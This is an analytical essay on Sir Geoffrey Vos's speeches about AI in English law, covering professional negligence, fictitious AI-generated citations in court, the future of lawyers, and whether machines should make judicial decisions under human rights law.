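Under the English law of negligence, professionals must use reasonable skill and care, and courts expect them to follow widely recognised practices. In his May 2024 lecture *Damned if you do and damned if you don't*, Vos argued that in every profession those practices would one day include using AI. A professional could then be liable for using it badly or for not using it at all.

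One of Vos's examples was an auditor with access to a tool that spots signs of fraud. If the auditor ignores the tool, checks a sample of invoices by hand and misses a fraud, the company could argue that any reasonable auditor would have used the tool and that it would have caught the fraud in time to prevent the loss. The company could also sue if the auditor uses the tool, accepts its clean report and misses forgeries that anyone reading the invoices would have noticed. Vos made the same point about failing to use a tool with the example of a doctor who refuses to use an effective AI tool to diagnose cancer.

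It is hard to decide when a tool is good enough for a court to expect people to use it. Vos asked how a court could say that it was reasonable to use an AI that was 99 per cent accurate but not one that was 95 per cent accurate, and added that accuracy cannot be measured on a single scale. A fraud detector that misses one case in a hundred is not much use if that case is the biggest. Accuracy may be easier to judge in medicine than in law, because a biopsy can show whether a diagnosis was right, while competent lawyers can disagree about whether a piece of advice was right.

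Vos also foresaw machines whose work would be too hard or expensive for humans to check. Professionals would then struggle to follow his own guidance, which tells them to check everything. He advised caution about any output that a human cannot evaluate, and called for ways to test whether a system is reliable. He said in 2024 that work on such tests had "hardly started".

Vos surprised people when he first raised the idea of liability for not using AI. At a later LawtechUK event he said such liability was "coming soon", according to Legal Futures' *It will soon be negligent not to use AI*. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* reports that the UKJT, in its legal statement of July 2026, accepts that liability can arise from using AI or from not using it. The statement supports Vos's view, but it comes from a taskforce he chaired and is not a court ruling.

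### False citations in the English courts

By February 2025, Vos was impatient with the Schwartz example. He complained that whenever he said AI would save time and money, someone would bring up a lawyer who had cited a fictitious case. He did not think "silly examples of bad practice" were a reason to shun a whole technology.

Four months later, on 6 June, the High Court gave judgment in *Ayinde*, which dealt with two such cases. In one, a pupil barrister (a trainee) had cited five non-existent cases in a homelessness claim against Haringey council. When the council's solicitor pointed this out, the reply called them "cosmetic errors". The pupil denied using AI for her research. Sharp thought the pupil had either included fake cases deliberately or used AI and falsely denied it, either of which would be contempt of court. The court did not bring contempt proceedings, partly because she was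 so junior and there were questions about her supervision, but it referred her to her regulator.

The other case was an £89.4 million claim against Qatar National Bank. The claimant had done legal research himself, partly with public AI tools, and his solicitor used the research without checking it. Of the 45 citations put before the court, 18 were to cases that did not exist. One of the 18 was attributed to the judge dealing with the application.

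Sharp listed other examples. A taxpayer had relied on nine invented tribunal decisions in 2023, and in May 2025 a former solicitor lost an appeal after citing 25 non-existent cases, although he too denied using AI. These examples show that the problem had continued for two years after Schwartz despite plenty of warnings, but not how common it was, because nobody had counted the filings without false citations.

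The court agreed with Vos that AI is a useful tool in litigation and that lawyers must check its research as they would check a trainee's. But it treated false citations as more than a few silly mistakes. It said that guidance "on its own is insufficient" and that heads of chambers and managing partners must take practical steps to make sure lawyers follow it. In future cases, it would ask whether those leaders had done so.

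Vos relied heavily on guidance. From 2024 he repeated three rules based on the guidance he and other senior judges had issued for the judiciary: understand what the AI does, keep confidential information out of public chatbots, and check the output before using it. At Legal Geek, four months after *Ayinde*, he said these rules would be obvious to a qualified lawyer. He did not mention the judgment, which was largely about lawyers who had not taken such precautions.

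Vos answered more directly in 2026. According to the Law Gazette, he told expert witnesses in June that "we are mistaken when we blame AI for our own inadequacies". In Sydney he called the argument from hallucinations "entirely flawed". He said that a lawyer who puts false material before a court deserves punishment whether it came from the lawyer, a pupil or a language model, and that it would be illogical to hold AI to a different standard from people.

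Vos was right about who is to blame, but a chatbot can still do more harm than a pupil who invents cases. Such pupils are rare and know that the cases are false, whereas a chatbot can invent cases for thousands of users who do not know, and the other side and the court then spend time looking for them. Professional discipline also does not apply to people without lawyers. In June 2023 Vos thought the risk from them was "even more palpable". By 2026 he was stressing the benefits, and said his colleagues found that many of these people's AI-written arguments were generally better than what such people used to submit. The arguments may have improved without removing the risk, since a well-organised argument can still cite a fake case.

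Vos had expected AI to hallucinate far less in 2026, but he still told the expert witnesses that it often makes "very subtle mistakes" and that they should check every word. A subtle mistake about what a real case decided is harder to catch than an invented case, which a quick search will expose.

### Whether lawyers will become redundant

Vos never thought that AI would make lawyers redundant. He told the Bar Council in 2023 that it was unlikely to reduce their work overall, because people's lives were getting more complicated and they would need someone to explain what the machines produced. In Sydney he added that people can take months to understand and accept conclusions that machines reach in seconds.

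In *Lawyers and Legal Education in the Machine Age* (2026), an April speech to law teachers, Vos said that lawyers would be needed "as much, if not more", but that AI was already leading law firms to recruit less. Lord Sales, deputy president of the Supreme Court, thought in November that the profession might need fewer lawyers overall, as Hilborne (2026) reported in *Sales*. He warned that juniors develop judgment by doing the routine work that AI is taking over, and suggested training some of them without AI so that they could check its output.

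## Judicial decisions made by machines

Vos thought cost would push lawyers into using AI, but he was slower to say the same of judges. In 2021 he ruled out judicial decisions by machines in an aside. By 2026 he thought them inevitable in routine cases, and wanted people to have a right to a human judge for final decisions about their lives.

### From suggesting settlements to deciding cases

In his May 2021 keynote at London International Disputes Week, Vos called for AI to suggest settlements, "not, of course, to determine outcomes". Algorithms would put proposals on the parties' screens as each point of dispute came up. He said he had deliberately left judicial decisions out of the speech.

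Vos took up the subject in his March 2022 lecture, where he pointed out that an online system can go only as fast as its slowest part, the human one. Many lawyers doubted that public confidence would survive judicial decisions made by AI. He answered that it would, "provided the public understand what is being decided by a machine" and can "question an AI driven decision before a human judge". He saw no reason not to begin with very minor decisions, such as extending a time limit by a few days.

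Vos repeated both conditions, with a small change, in the McNair lecture in April 2023. He said that the parties had to know which decisions came from machines, and that there always had to be "the option of an appeal to a human judge". An appeal can be much narrower than a chance to question the whole decision. He also said that intensely personal decisions about the welfare of children were ones that "humans are unlikely ever to accept being decided by machines". In commercial cases he expected the necessary controls to become very complex, and he thought automated decisions were still "a long way away".

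By June Vos was more optimistic. He told the Law Society of Scotland that parties to commercial and compensation disputes might come to trust machines "more quickly than many might expect". He compared this with diagnosing melanomas, where a machine has data on many more skin cancers than any doctor has seen. However, a diagnosis is easier to check than an award of damages.

In Manchester in March 2024, Vos said "it may not be long before parties will be asking" why a machine could not make routine decisions more quickly, with a right of appeal to a human judge. In 2022, the question had been whether the public would put up with machine-made decisions.

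### Seven more days, or a child taken into care

Vos's argument in these years rests on four premises:

1. A machine can make a certain kind of decision as reliably as a judge, and far faster and more cheaply.
2. The parties will know that a machine made it.
3. Anyone who disagrees can go to a human judge.
4. If all this is true, people will keep their confidence in the courts.

Vos concluded that courts could hand such decisions over to machines. His argument is much stronger when a defendant wants seven more days to file a defence than when parents are fighting a council's application to take their child into care.

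A program needs only a few facts to decide whether to grant the seven-day extension, such as the reason for the request, whether the defendant has asked before, and whether the delay would upset a hearing date. Wrongly granting the request delays the claimant by a week, but the defendant can lose the whole case if it is wrongly refused, because a claimant can ask for judgment when no defence arrives in time. A sensible system would let the program grant extensions but send every refusal to a judge.

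In the care case, the court has to decide who is telling the truth about a bruise, and then predict how the child would get on at home and away from it. It is very hard to measure how reliably a machine or a judge makes such predictions, because nobody sees the life the child would have had under the other decision.

A court can easily tell the defendant that a program dealt with the request, but keeping the parents properly informed is harder if a judge makes the order after reading a machine's recommendation. The court could truthfully tell them that a judge had decided, and they would still not know what had influenced the judge. The condition about what people must know therefore has to cover advice from machines as well as decisions.

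A right of appeal does not help much in either case. An appeal over seven days would probably take longer than that. The parents would face an appeal court that, as Vos explained at Durham in 2025, does not overturn a decision just because it would have taken a different view of the facts. That restraint makes sense when the first judge has watched the witnesses give evidence. If a machine had decided first, the parents would need a full rehearing, so using the machine would have saved very little.

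Few people would care whether a judge or a machine granted a short extension, but Vos thought people would probably never accept a machine's decision about a child. In 2023, this was the only reason he gave for keeping children's cases with judges. The problems with reliability and appeals are better reasons, because they would remain even if people came to accept such decisions.

Vos's favourite example, assessing damages for an injury, falls between these two cases. At Durham he suggested that claimants might rather have an AI calculate their damages on established principles than wait two years for a judge to reach a similar figure. This is persuasive if both sides agree on the injury. If the insurer says the claimant is exaggerating the pain, someone has to decide whom to believe before the damages can be calculated.

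### Why Vos turned to human rights

Vos became more concerned about human oversight of AI decisions in late 2024. At Legal Geek that October, he warned that such oversight might soon become impractical, according to TheLawyerMag's *AI oversight by humans could become impractical, UK judge warns*. On 19 November he took part in the Swiss Institute of Comparative Law's conference *Global Perspectives on Judging* in Lausanne.

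The speakers there disagreed about AI, as Vos recounted in his Blackstone lecture eight days later. Zhiyu Li, a Durham academic, explained how Chinese judges used it to handle large caseloads and keep their judgments consistent. Jean Aloise Ndiaye, of Senegal's Supreme Court, warned of recolonisation by foreign technology. Scott Schlegel, an appeal judge from Louisiana, thought AI could never replace human decisions in trial courts.

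Vos was particularly interested in the view of Marc Clément, an administrative judge in Lyon, that officials can easily get around European rules against fully automated decisions. A machine can work out the answers in thousands of pension, benefit or immigration cases, and an official can then sign the list. Formally, a human has decided every case, but perhaps nobody has examined any of them.

In the Blackstone lecture, Vos said that if an AI could write a judgment in minutes and a judge needed days or weeks to check it, the judge might have to accept it. He placed decisions on a spectrum, from mechanical ones, such as calculating a pension, through complex legal advice and judgments, to those that depended on empathy, such as removing a child from its parents or switching off life support. He feared that cost would eventually lead to machines making decisions across the whole spectrum,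 even if a human still signed them.

He did not think existing law would prevent this. Article 22 of the GDPR, the European data protection law that Britain kept after Brexit, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects. Because of the word "solely", the article could still allow the signed list. He said asking people for consent would not help, because they would give it as routinely as they accept website cookies. Telling them in advance that a machine would decide would not be enough either, although their knowing this had been one of his two conditions since 2022.

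Vos suggested a new fundamental right, perhaps to "material human consideration of decisions requiring empathy or emotional intelligence". Signing a list of decisions would presumably not count as material consideration. He admitted it was hard to say which decisions required empathy, since a low damages award might upset an injured pedestrian too. It would be easier to define the right by what a person stands to lose, such as their liberty, home or children.

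### The right to an independent tribunal

The European Convention on Human Rights is a treaty drafted after the Second World War, and British courts apply it through the Human Rights Act 1998. Article 6 entitles anyone who has a dispute about their civil rights or faces a criminal charge to a fair and public hearing, within a reasonable time, before "an independent and impartial tribunal established by law". It does not expressly require the tribunal to be human.

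In the Blackstone lecture, Vos doubted that article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights would protect people from machine-made decisions. He reasoned that an AI might one day be demonstrably fair, and that if a judge took the final decision on its advice, it would be hard to argue that the tribunal was not independent. At Durham in May 2025, he said his recent lectures had led him to suggest considering "whether and how" to amend the Convention to protect people in an age of hugely capable AI. By then he thought an AI was probably not an independent and impartial tribunal, though he could "see both sides of that argument".

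An amendment to article 6 could strengthen or weaken its protection. If an AI can be a proper tribunal, people may need a new right to a human judge. If it cannot, Vos said, courts might breach the article whenever machine learning informed a judgment, and it might have to be softened to allow useful help from machines.

Vos gave two main reasons why a machine was not independent and impartial. Its training dictates its answers, and it cannot feel empathy or show mercy. He conceded that upbringing and education shape human judges too. Empathy is an odd test of impartiality, since sympathy for one side can make a judge less impartial. Control over the software is a better reason to doubt a machine's independence, which normally means freedom from pressure by the government or the parties. If a ministry bought the software and could change it overnight, the government could alter the results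 of thousands of cases at once, including cases against itself.

Vos also revised his view of children's cases, calling his earlier statement "perhaps too unequivocal". Others had since persuaded him that some people might prefer a machine to take the emotion out of a decision about a child's custody or the end of a life. He recalled a school debate in which most people thought the public would never accept speed cameras.

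At Legal Geek in October 2025, Vos said that nobody could really tell him why AI should not assess injury damages in a couple of minutes. He gave three reasons for caution about machine-made decisions in general: judicial decisions are people's last resort, machines may never fully mimic human empathy and insight, and an AI reflects the state of knowledge at one point in time, so human thinking might stop shaping the law.

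The first reason is weak if people can still appeal to a human judge, a difficulty Vos had recognised at Durham. The last reason is stronger, because English judges develop the law through the cases that reach them, and they might see far fewer new problems if machines settled most disputes.

Vos called for "a serious debate now, before it is too late" about what rights people should have and which decisions they want human judges to make. He asked, for example, whether a criminal should be able to choose to be sentenced by a machine instead of a judge.

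### Appeals, deference and confidence

A right of appeal protects people only if they use it. Suppose a program awards £4,000 for an injury for which a judge would have given £4,600. Few claimants would spend months and risk legal costs to recover another £600, even if they knew about the difference. If the program undervalued every injury of that kind, thousands of people could lose money, with few appeals to reveal the fault. A judge with the same habit would affect only the people whose cases they heard.

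In his April 2026 speech to law teachers, Vos gave an example that supports this objection. He thought the erratic decisions of irritable judges in the past were "probably appealed no more often" than those of more reliable judges today. He used the example to argue that confidence in the system matters as much as precise outcomes, but it also suggests that a low number of appeals is poor evidence that decisions are right. At Durham he had said that people could track and evaluate the outcomes of machine-made decisions. Judges could therefore check a random sample, whether or not anyone had appealed.

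Judges may also defer to the machine, as Vos himself worried in the Blackstone lecture. Cost is less of a problem on appeal, because judges would have to look at far fewer cases. But the machine's written reasons may not help them much. Vos mentioned at Durham that machines in experiments in some countries had produced equally compelling reasons for opposite decisions. A judge could avoid deferring by reaching a view before seeing the machine's answer, but that would use up most of the time the machine was supposed to save, and Vos had no solution to this.

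Public confidence also differs from correctness, since people can trust a biased system or distrust an accurate one. According to The Global Legal Post's *London disputes market would benefit from change*, Lord Neuberger, a former Master of the Rolls, expected in 2023 that machine decisions would be quicker, cheaper and more consistent, but he listed unconscious bias, lack of transparency and public acceptability as separate difficulties.

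Vos replied at Durham that legal questions often have more than one right answer. In cases about children or the end of life, he said, it may matter more whether society "accepts and empathises with the outcome". That is a fair answer for decisions that depend on values, but it does not work for damages if a program consistently gives women less than men for the same injury. Courts would need to meet Vos's two conditions and also publish tests for bias and error.

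Lord Sumption, a retired Supreme Court judge, made a more basic objection in June 2026. In an article quoted in Scottish Legal News' *Lord Sumption warns AI should never replace human judges*, he called judging "an inherently human business" in which impressions and moral and emotional responses matter. He also thought people would be less willing to accept losing if the decision seemed to come from a machine.

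Vos had already agreed with part of this at Durham, where he said that people value the idiosyncratic qualities that make us human. But in his April 2026 speech in Edinburgh, *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary*, he said that young people did not share older lawyers' hostility to faster and cheaper decisions by machines. Neither man supported his claim about public attitudes with a survey. Sumption is convincing about the care case, where the judge has to form an impression of the parents, but his argument is much weaker for a seven-day extension. A defendant whose father has just died might want sympathy, but a form with a box for bereavement would probably work nearly as well as a judge reading an email.

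### AI as a help to judges

Judges in England and Wales can already use AI to assist them, which is different from letting it decide cases. The guidance behind Vos's three rules dates from December 2023, and the judiciary revised it in April and October 2025. The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (2025) also covers clerks, judicial assistants, legal advisers and other support staff.

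In Manchester, Vos called the first version of the guidance "somewhat cautious". According to the law firm Wiggin's summary of an updated version, *AI and the Judiciary*, judges may find AI helpful for summarising long texts and for administration, but the guidance warns against using it for legal research or analysis. The October 2025 revision added more on hallucinations and biased training data, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025). It also explained where to report private information accidentally put into a public tool.

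Judges remain personally responsible for everything produced in their name, as Sir Colin Birss stressed in a statement quoted in UK Human Rights Blog's *The latest judicial guidance on AI* (2025). That responsibility gives them good reason to check an AI's work but no extra time to do it. Even a summary can affect a decision, because a judge who relies on a summary of 2,000 pages may never notice what it leaves out.

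### Consent and the final human decision

In *Justice for all, justice for the accused*, a speech at the Old Bailey in February 2026, Vos said he expected people to want machines to decide their minor disputes once they understood how much quicker and cheaper that would be. But he said "it must be a fundamental human right" for other humans to determine final outcomes, unless people had accepted another method in advance. He wanted to consider whether people should be able to agree to a machine's decision in criminal cases, and even on appeal.

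Vos pointed to the 60 million small disputes that eBay claims to resolve each year. In a June speech, *AI in Arbitration* (2026), he said he very much doubted that humans decided them, though he did not know whether machines did.

In Edinburgh on 30 April, Vos said it was "now inevitable that basic economics will dictate" that machines would inform or direct routine judicial decisions. He cited a recommendation by Le Club des Juristes, a French legal group, to consider algorithms for injury compensation, and said that judges in China, Brazil and Argentina already used AI extensively to inform their decisions. He expected that courts would at first use such programs only if the parties agreed, but that acceptance would "rapidly become automatic".

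In the same speech, Vos said people should give up their right to a human decision only "with their eyes open", with fully informed consent and after Parliament had changed the law. It is hard to see how consent can be both automatic and fully informed, and automatic consent is close to the cookie consent he had dismissed in the Blackstone lecture. A claimant who can have a machine's decision today or a judge's in two years has little choice. To make the choice real, the courts would have to offer a human judge reasonably quickly, which would cost money.

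By June, Vos was sure that AI would eventually be "the judicial decision-maker in some fields". He acknowledged that nobody had yet built and tested the necessary models. He thought arbitration could move faster than the courts because the parties choose their own procedure. The American Arbitration Association had already announced an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. The AI drafts an award, which a human arbitrator reviews.

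The judiciary took a more cautious position on 9 October 2026, three weeks before Vos retired. Birss issued the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, under which AI will "support but not replace judicial decision-making". AI may not determine outcomes or replace a judge's reasoning, assessment of evidence or use of discretion, according to Scottish Legal News' *England: Judiciary sets out safeguards for use of AI*. Judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK and have no web access.

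These rules clearly leave the care case to a judge. They probably do the same for the seven-day extension, since granting one is a use of discretion, unless the courts treat it as administration. In his March 2022 lecture, Vos had classed very minor questions, such as whether a response was due on Monday or Wednesday, as administration.

The judiciary has been testing AI on lower-risk work such as summaries, transcripts and chronologies. Scottish Legal News reported that the trials also looked at how much human checking the results needed. As with lawyers' drafts, this checking could use up much of the time saved. If judges stop checking, their approval will mean little.
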